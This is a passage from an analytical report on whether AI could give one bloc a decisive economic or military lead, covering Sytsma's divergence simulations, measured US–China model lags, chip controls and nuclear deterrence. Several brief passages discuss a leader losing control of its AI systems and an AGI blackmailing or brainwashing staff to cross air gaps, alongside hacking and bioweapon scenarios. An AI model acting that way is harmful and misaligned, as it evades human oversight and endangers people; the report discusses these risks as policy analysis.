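Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, divided among the four lengths of head start and the two speeds of capital adjustment. He drew the other uncertain values at random from the ranges in the table. He counted how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A leader that started out equal to the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get that far ahead. Few of the forecasts in the previous section have any economy growing that fast.

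| Head start | Capital adjustment | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead faded in about 20% of runs however long the head start was, because the test for whether a lead grows doesn't include the size of the head start. A longer head start only means the feedback starts from a larger gap, so more of the growing leads reach 100-fold in time.

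Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. Hardware reinvestment accounted for 80 and the flywheel alone for two. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

The flywheel almost never appears, even though the parameter ranges favour it, because the leader usually runs short of hardware as deployment grows. After that, the lead can keep growing only if the leader's extra income buys hardware quickly enough. The ranges favour the flywheel because βρ is 0.25 when β and ρ are both 0.5, the middle of their range, while ab can't exceed 0.108 without an intelligence explosion.

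### Could the follower still stop it?

Sytsma next took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap and let the follower intervene when the gap was only fivefold. He tested two policies. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of computing hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

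Strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap in 92.8% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 11.5% of those with one. In the explosion cases where it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. Strong containment worked in 19.3% of the cases without an explosion and 0.8% of those with one. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more strongly. Strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of the explosion cases if the follower acted early enough.

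Denial rarely succeeds against intelligence explosions, largely because the policy is so mild. Even the strong version lowers a by only 0.06. Positive values of a are spread evenly up to 0.5, so this turns about 12% of them negative, which is close to the 11.5% success rate. The same calculation gives 8% for the medium version and 4% for the weak one, compared with 6.2% and 3.0% in the simulations. Halting the leader's automated research would work much better, if the follower had any way to do it.

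That is doubtful even for the milder policies. Denial resembles the export controls that the United States, usually treated as the leader, applies to China, but in the simulations the follower applies them to the leader. To do this, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person would need to control something the leader couldn't get elsewhere, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines.

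The follower would also have to notice the danger early. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models AI progress that begins to amplify itself and finds that it can at first look like ordinary acceleration.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Most of the divergence in the simulations results from the range Sytsma chose for a. The simulations draw the value of a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in five draws out of eight. Every run with a positive a diverges, because b is always negative and μ is never large enough to outweigh c. The results therefore don't show that the leader has about an even chance of getting 100 times richer than its rival.

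The results depend heavily on whether a is positive. With even sampling, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have a positive a, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about 5%. The 5% is the relevant figure for someone who doesn't expect the leader to have an intelligence explosion. Even that figure depends on the ranges for β and ρ, which Sytsma says have no empirical precedent.

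The upper limit for a comes from a short calculation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. The 1.4 is the current yearly growth of AI software efficiency, in logarithms, equivalent to doubling every six months. He assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, hence the (4 − 1), and that half of it would matter for technology in general. The 0.25 is the share of the speed-up that never reaches the follower. His evidence for the half is that algorithms account for roughly 40% to 60% of improvements in leading AI systems, but he cites none for the quarter. If only 5% of the speed-up never reached the follower, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and *a* would be positive in about a quarter of draws.

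The calculation also doesn't match how the model uses its result. It gives a difference in growth rates, which would widen the gap by a constant 0.5 a year. The model instead multiplies a by the existing gap, so the gap widens faster and faster. The two agree only when the gap, T, is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A steady 0.5 a year would still produce a 100-fold technology gap in about nine years. But the lead would not be feeding itself, and it would stop widening once the follower had automated its research to the same degree.

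### How long could an intelligence explosion continue?

Sytsma holds a constant fixed for all 20 years. Burtsev instead compares how much improvements in AI speed up research with how quickly the remaining discoveries get harder. Progress amplifies itself only while the first effect is stronger. In Burtsev's simulations, this phase eventually ends unless a new scientific approach opens up more discoveries. The advances made during it remain, so a short phase could leave a leader well ahead without the gap continuing to widen.

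Burtsev shows that several laboratories can sustain an explosion together, even if none could alone, as long as they learn enough from each other. In that case, a leader that cut itself off to protect its secrets could end the feedback it relied on.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a one-point gain on an index of AI capability raises research productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think newer systems are probably approaching that threshold.

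Crossing that threshold would not necessarily make *a* greater than zero. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones do not. Because *T* measures productivity in the whole economy, a country's lead in *T* could shrink even during an intelligence explosion in its laboratories.

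### What faster copying would do

The fastest catch-up in Sytsma's simulations (a = −0.30) halves the technology gap in a little over two years. He based the range of a on how quickly knowledge from research and development becomes obsolete, usually estimated at about 15% a year. AI companies may copy each other much faster than that.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the follower closes about 11% of the capability gap every month by learning from the leader, roughly four times Sytsma's fastest rate. Gan chose this rate to fit a scenario in which a follower six months behind takes a year to catch a leader that has stopped advancing, so it isn't a measurement either.

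Sytsma built the flywheel scenario to show dominance without an intelligence explosion, but it ends in convergence if copying is as fast as Gan assumes. At that rate, a is about −1.28. The lead still grows while hardware is plentiful, because ab (0.26) is less than βρ (0.81). Once hardware is short, the lead fades, because a(c + μ) (0.13) is greater than βμ (0.09). The comparison is rough, since Gan measures the capability of the best AI models and Sytsma measures the productivity of whole economies, and firms may take years to use a copied model well.

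### When a growing gap is still a small one

In over a quarter of all runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold by year 20. The leader in these runs was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. Sytsma counts them as decisive economic advantages because the feedback is strong enough to widen the gap eventually. But a leader with a middling technology advantage (φ = 0.5) gets technology 65% better than its rival's in the first year, so an average income lead of 30% after two decades hardly suggests that the follower has run out of options.

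The model also measures income per person, which is a poor guide to power when populations differ. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if its income per person were a fifth of the American level, the point at which Sytsma's interventions begin, it would still produce about four fifths as much in total. With a 100-fold gap in income per person, it would produce about 4% as much.

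### What if the blocs lead in different things?

In every simulation, any head starts in technology, deployment and hardware all belong to the same bloc. A real follower might have worse models but use them more widely. Sytsma mentions China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, but he points out that it did little to close the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. By the same reasoning, an American lead in models might do little to stop China from getting ahead in deployment and infrastructure.

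The equations allow for this. In the flywheel scenario with plentiful hardware, a equals b and β equals ρ, so the bloc with the larger combined lead in technology and deployment pulls away. If the United States is ahead by 0.2 in technology but behind by 0.3 in deployment, China has the larger combined lead, and the feedback that Sytsma attributes to the leader would carry China past the United States.

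*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the US and Chinese economies. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead as long as AI only assists workers. Once AI can produce things independently, output depends mainly on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are. China can then narrow the gap and, under some conditions, overtake the United States. Replacing human workers with AI gives the leader its decisive advantage in Sytsma's model, but here it helps the follower.

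The link between income and hardware is also looser than in the model. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. A follower backed by investors or its own government could buy hardware well before it had the income to pay for it. The leader could also use outside funding, so such funding weakens the hardware route without clearly favouring either side.

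### What the model leaves out

In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption that AI can do all human work and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. But while people still do much of the work, deploying more AI adds less to income, which weakens the feedback from deployment. The economists who stress bottlenecks would expect that period to be long.

The model also has only two blocs, with no trade in goods between them. A follower can't form an alliance, buy AI services from a neutral country or use the leader's exports to catch up. Governments don't fall, workers don't resist automation, and nobody goes to war. Some of these omissions favour the leader, since an alliance, for example, might give the follower more resources. Others favour the follower, because a talented follower might otherwise lose its best researchers to the richer bloc.

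Another assumption is that AI reliably does what its operators want. This matters most in runs with an intelligence explosion, where the gap grows fastest and, if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, the leader is most likely to lose control of its systems. A run in which the leader lost control would still count in the model as a win for the leader.

In the report's preface, Sytsma describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" once the feedback takes hold, but in the conclusion says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't have to be permanent. The conclusion fits the results better. The simulations cover only 20 years, and in most of the cases without an intelligence explosion, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could still prevent the 100-fold gap through strong denial if it had the means.

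## How fast do rivals catch up?

Sytsma's results depend heavily on how fast followers copy the leader, and neither he nor Gan measured that. Earlier technologies spread at very different speeds. For AI, several organisations now track how many months followers are behind the leader, at least for released models.

### Two earlier leads

In the late eighteenth century, Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by banning the export of textile machinery and the emigration of the workers who knew how to build it. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, memorized the designs and left anyway in 1789. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain still made 23% of the world's manufactured goods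 in 1880, against 15% for the United States and 9% for Germany. By 1913 the United States made 32%, Germany 15% and Britain 14%.

Most countries didn't close the gap. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although steam engines and power looms were widely known for most of that time. France ruled Mali from the 1890s until 1960, so Mali's record doesn't show the effect of copying alone, but Mali is not unusual. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri traced 25 technologies across 139 countries and found that inventions now reach poor countries sooner than they used to. The internet reached them only about six years later than it reached rich countries. But the gap in how much countries use these technologies has grown. A country can have an invention and still lack the money, electricity and trained workers to use it widely.

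The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended much sooner. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA had judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project, had passed its plutonium bomb design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. But the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. The monopoly would have been short anyway because Stalin had given the project first claim on the country's scientists, uranium and prison labour.

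Knowing how to build nuclear weapons did not give rivals an equal arsenal. The United States had about 170 bombs by the end of 1949. It also tested the first two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested one. Most other countries never built nuclear weapons, partly because they promised not to in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A rival can copy an AI model from a fairly small amount of information, as the Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb. But using AI throughout an economy takes chips, power stations and reorganised firms. These would be as hard for Mali to acquire as factories.

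### Counting the gap in months

Most estimates of the AI gap compare new models with older ones. An evaluator tests a new Chinese model, finds the American model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. Since the result depends on which tests are used, evaluators try to combine scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, borrows a method called item response theory from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, choosing the values that best fit the results. The chance that a model solves a task is:

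P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI scales the ability scores so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its spring 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as good. On a task where V4 Pro had a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to a model that Z.ai, another Chinese company, released in June.

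The research group Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the index to compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model then available was not significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score.

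UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking and related skills. The institute, a British government body, gave models 70 short tasks and tested them on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used Epoch's index to assess Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026.

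| Evaluator | What it compared | Period or release date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
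| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | June 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | June 2026 | 4 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, general ability | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The gap between the US and China overlaps with the gap between closed and open models, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is less clear than how large it is. In British tests of cyber skills, the gap was narrowing, while Epoch found that open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind.

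### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggests that the American lead had collapsed. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, put the new gap at perhaps three to five months.

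How far Kimi K3 lags depends on the skill being measured. On a popular index from the company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. But 58% of that index consists of short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, and Kimi K3 is unusually good at both. In difficult mathematics, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Chris McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that a joint British and American assessment put Kimi K3 closer to six months behind in cyber skills, which is at the short end of Amodei's range.

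Percentages make the gap look smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet China Daily, gives about 3% in October. These figures come from different sets of tests and are a poor guide to how far behind China is in time. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, because the questions had become too easy to separate them. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

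Companies also choose which results to publish. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind, not eight. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which would make its own estimate of the gap too small.

Company releases and public tests don't show how capable a laboratory's unreleased models are. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and at first only selected partners could use it. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back stronger models when Kimi K3 appeared. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but if the leader waits longer than its rivals to release models, release dates understate its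 lead.

In the latest forecast, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the gap could widen, with Chinese models falling up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. A nine-month gap would still be close to the average of seven months since 2023.

### How followers learn

Some of the most valuable knowledge is public. In 2017, Google researchers published the idea behind today's language models, called attention, which lets a model weigh each piece of a text against all the others. This calculation requires much more computation as texts get longer. Brendan Burke, an industry analyst interviewed in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), credits Chinese laboratories with algorithms that cut its complexity by a factor of about ten. When those laboratories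 release their models, American companies can study the algorithms, so publication helps the leader as well as its rivals.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a more disputed way to catch up. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of buying bulk subscriptions to American models to distill them. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Anthropic had earlier accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might look similar to ordinary heavy use.

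Outsiders don't know how much of rivals' catching up is due to distillation. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August 2025, and considered distillation one possible reason. But the index may also favour skills that are easy to train for, and followers benefit from knowing which approaches work. Distillation is also hard to define or measure, because having a stronger model grade a weaker one's answers can transfer ability even if no answers are copied.

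A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would immediately match that model. But the leader's next release would restore its lead unless the rival could also improve the stolen model. Open-weight releases make a model's weights available to everyone legally. If it has the hardware for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, a country with no AI developer of its own can run Kimi K3 and be about as far behind the United States as China's best open model is.

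People also take knowledge with them when they move, as Slater did. The migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89%, according to The Next Web's account of the Stanford AI Index. If the researchers who stay away work for Chinese companies instead, the United States loses some of the skilled people its lead used to attract.

Chips are the hardest part to copy, so followers smuggle or rent them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) lists several cases. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law controlled the sale of the chips but not their remote use.

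### What have the chip controls done?

The United States has 74% of the world's compute, according to a White House estimate that Osmonbekov reports. Even if China had all the rest, the United States would have almost three times as much. An analysis that Anthropic cites expects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027. American private investment in AI is 23 times China's, although this comparison leaves out Chinese state funding.

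A lag of about half a year seems small given such differences. Anthropic says that smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation have made up for much of the shortage, and that the controls would have worked better without these loopholes. It notes that executives at Chinese AI companies name compute as a main constraint. Burke thinks the shortage also pushed Chinese laboratories to become more efficient, while their American rivals had enough compute to keep using an inefficient method.

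Both accounts can be true. But an efficiency gain that rivals can copy helps whoever has more chips the most. If two countries both use an algorithm that makes every chip ten times as useful, the one with five times as many chips still has five times as much effective compute. Efficiency gains that a follower makes out of necessity can therefore help it survive a chip shortage, but they don't cancel the leader's advantage unless the follower keeps its algorithm secret.

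Test scores can't show what the US controls on AI chips achieved, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without them. The gap has clearly not grown steadily since the main controls began in 2022. The controls may have a larger effect on how much AI China can run. scaling01 points out that two countries with equally good models would still be unequal if one could run many more copies, and run them faster. In the terms of Sytsma's model, the gap in technology would be small, but the gaps in hardware and deployment would be large.

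Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures business use of AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well for a fifth of the cost. On those tasks, a follower might do as much useful work as the leader with considerably less hardware. American models keep their advantage on the most difficult tasks, which include much of AI research.

### Anthropic's case for a compounding lead

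Anthropic argued in its May 2026 paper that if the United States and its allies closed the loopholes, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A company with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. As AI takes over more of the research, a company with better models and more chips to run them on can improve its next model faster. Anthropic concludes that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead in AI.

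The paper does not derive the range of 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation gives a similar one. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both countries have equally good software now, China would match today's American models once its software became 11 times as efficient. That would take about 3.5 doublings, or 21 months if efficiency doubles every six months, as Sytsma assumes. If China's compute also doubled every year, it would take about 14 months.

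In this calculation, the lag stays the same as long as America has 11 times as much compute and software improves at the same rate. The lag grows if the ratio grows, by six months for each doubling if China's own compute is fixed. It also grows if American software pulls ahead and the improvements don't leak. Anthropic's argument requires the lag to keep growing in at least one of these ways, and the second would be new. So far Chinese companies have learned enough from American models, or discovered enough for themselves, to stay about a year or less behind for most of the period since 2023.

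Leading companies' use of AI for their own research is the most likely thing to change how fast rivals catch up. A company can use a model for research before customers, and anyone hoping to distil it, get access. It can also keep the resulting algorithms to itself. But Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories also use American models to speed up their research, so a company that sells access to its best research model gives rivals some of the same speedup. Withholding the model would protect the company's lead but give up income that pays for more chips.

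Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and laws against distillation would protect its products. It published the paper while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls, and The Decoder doesn't consider the timing a coincidence. This interest is a good reason to check the paper's evidence but doesn't justify dismissing it. CAISI's measurements support the paper's cautious statement that American models were at least several months ahead. The paper's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead exceeds most past measurements. In Epoch's record since 2023, Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind.

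*Mutually Assured Deregulation* had already objected to the assumption behind such forecasts, that a lead in AI will last. Kimi K3, released two months after Anthropic's paper, strengthened that objection. Anthropic could reply that the loopholes were still open, as in the second of its two scenarios for 2028, where Chinese models remain only a few months behind. Its forecast will be easier to judge if the United States closes the loopholes, because we could then see whether the gap widens.

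Even in Anthropic's preferred scenario, the United States does not gain a permanent advantage. China matches the American capabilities of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, and the United States has to keep enforcing its controls to stay ahead. The paper describes "an ongoing contest for advantage" rather than a race with a finish line. Anthropic also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster at home and selling them more cheaply abroad. The company made a much stronger claim in an earlier pitch deck, where it predicted that nobody would be able to catch the leaders in later cycles.

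### When the same number of months is worth more

The gap in ability between rivals can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. The best models gained about six points a year on Epoch AI's index before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and have gained 14 points a year since. A seven-month lag therefore used to mean a gap of about 3.5 points and now means a gap of about eight, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

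The length of tasks AI can complete gives a similar result. scaling01 reports that the longest software tasks AI can do with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a person, double in length about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can do tasks about 3.4 times as long.

Backward-looking measurements would also be slow to reveal that a leader was pulling away. Suppose both countries gain one point of ability a month and the follower is seven months behind. The leader then automates its research and starts gaining two points a month, while the follower continues as before. Seven months later, the follower reaches the level the leader had when it sped up, so an evaluator still reports a lag of seven months. But the gap has doubled from seven points to 14, and at its present speed the follower needs 14 months to reach the leader's current level.

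scaling01 calls the second number the forward-looking gap. For Moonshot and Z.ai to match Mythos Preview, the analyst's central estimates were 8.6 and 8.8 months from its announcement, compared with a backward-looking gap of about five months for Kimi K3. Forward-looking estimates are less certain because they extend past trends, and a single good Chinese model could overturn them.

The value of the extra ability depends on how quickly the leader can use it. If a manufacturer takes two years to reorganise around a new model, its foreign competitors will have an equally good one long before it finishes reorganising. Software security can change much faster. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead of four to seven months over open-weight models gives them time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools.

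## Could the leader win militarily, and would rivals let it happen?

Since 2023, Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. Whether seven months could decide a war depends on how many new weapons the leader could invent and build in that time. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

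Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

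His arithmetic is roughly right. A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal speed, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. But at that speed a seven-month lead would equal only about six years, and few people would expect an army with weapons six years newer to win in 100 hours.

Amodei implied a much faster pace in June 2026, when he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. More than four centuries separate the two, so AI would have to speed up military progress well over a hundredfold for the comparison to hold. He offers it as an illustration and doesn't derive it.

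Aschenbrenner also describes a shorter route that requires a lead of only a few months. The first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders and their families with small drones, or design new biological weapons. These methods would require far fewer factories than building a robot army.

### Building the weapons

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that a better weapon is useless until someone produces it in quantity and soldiers learn to use it. The collection was published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Even a brilliant plan for drone swarms would need factories and then thousands of decisions about how to fit the swarms into an army. The people making those decisions have conflicting interests and know things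 that others don't. Fearon suspects that the country that best reorganises its arms industry will gain the most militarily from AGI, and success at this probably depends more on a country's government than on its AI.

The leader would also have to keep replacing what it built. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), another Perry World House paper, uses the example of the war in Ukraine, where both sides have answered new drones with jamming and nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so the rate of resupply would limit how much AGI could help.

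Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories too. A thousandfold increase in output takes ten doublings. That would take ten years at Davidson's estimate of one doubling a year soon after AGI, or two and a half years at one doubling every three months. A follower that began the same build-up seven months late would have time to arm itself in either case, but it would have only two thirds as much equipment as the leader if output doubled every year, and a fifth as much if it doubled every three months.

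The sceptics have some historical support. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Iraq is also a poor comparison for China. Weisiger accepts that an unprepared army should not fight an elite one, but he expects AGI to make less difference against an advanced military, which could get many of the benefits of speed from weaker AI.

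### The limits of intelligence in war

No opponent can reliably outguess a commander who chooses at random. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender can block only one. If the attacker flips a coin, the defender will block the right road half the time, however intelligent the defender is. Fearon and Weisiger both use this argument to show that even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Superintelligence could still help the defender by producing enough drones to block both roads, and then hiding the choice of road would not protect the attacker.

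In 1940 Germany defeated France by drawing Allied forces into the Low Countries and attacking through the Ardennes. If the Allies had noticed the Ardennes attack earlier, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. Weisiger argues that an AGI might have found the best plan available, but that the plan would still have been a gamble. Similarly, an AGI could find the way through prepared defences with the fewest losses, but those losses could still be heavy. Fearon guesses that better targeting would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross the ground.

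Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to outperform people in cyberwar, but he expects air gaps, which physically separate systems from outside networks, to protect the most important targets. He was writing in November 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in Amodei's words "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Mythos makes a large advantage against connected systems more plausible, but it doesn't give attackers a way across an air gap. Fearon considers whether an AGI could cross one by blackmailing or brainwashing staff, and admits he isn't sure what anyone could do about it.

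Even a military victory may not give the leader political control. The United States had more than enough force in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AGI could make occupation harder, because people who suspect that every friendly message is enemy propaganda may resist more fiercely.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and this may be the biggest difference between the Gulf War and a war over AI. Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population. Now even a weak state with nuclear weapons can do an invader more harm than the invader would accept. That is why Fearon considers even North Korea quite secure against invasion.

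He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country fighting for its survival has reason to accept more risk than one seeking extra power, even if AGI has made its rival much richer.

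To escape this, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons on the ground or stop nearly all of them in flight. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of drones the size of mice would cross the border and sabotage the rest, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As a recent example of superior defences, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which Israel and its allies reportedly shot down 99% of 300 missiles.

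A defence that stopped 99% of 300 nuclear warheads would still let three through, which would be a disaster. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 300, it would need about a 99.96% chance of stopping each one. Twelve interceptors per warhead would be enough if each had an even chance of hitting and they all failed independently. But they would often fail together, since a decoy that fools the sensors draws all 12 to the wrong target. Fearon expects attackers to use many decoys, along with missiles that change course at random, and thinks the tracking problem would soon become too hard for any computer.

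A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Fearon points out that nobody could rehearse this at full scale. An AI might estimate that the plan had a 95% chance of success, but a president could not check the figure.

The rival would also adapt. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. Fearon suggests that countries could hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside an enemy's territory. He also reports a suggestion to move missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. Some of these measures would be dangerous, since a country that found a rival's bomb hidden in one of its ports might go to war.

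Fearon cites Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields as evidence that smuggling weapons is practical. Ukraine had hidden the drones deep inside Russia. The attack also supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because the drones hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Aschenbrenner describes locating "even the quietest current nuclear submarines", whereas Fearon assumes that a rival would notice its deterrent weakening and have time to repair it. A country can add decoys or air gaps fairly quickly, but building new submarines takes years. The leader's best chance would therefore come right after a sudden, secret advance. Fearon doubts that many leaders would take it, because they would rarely have enough to gain.

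Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that predicting how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason to doubt Fearon's confidence, but it adds no support for Aschenbrenner's list of weapons.

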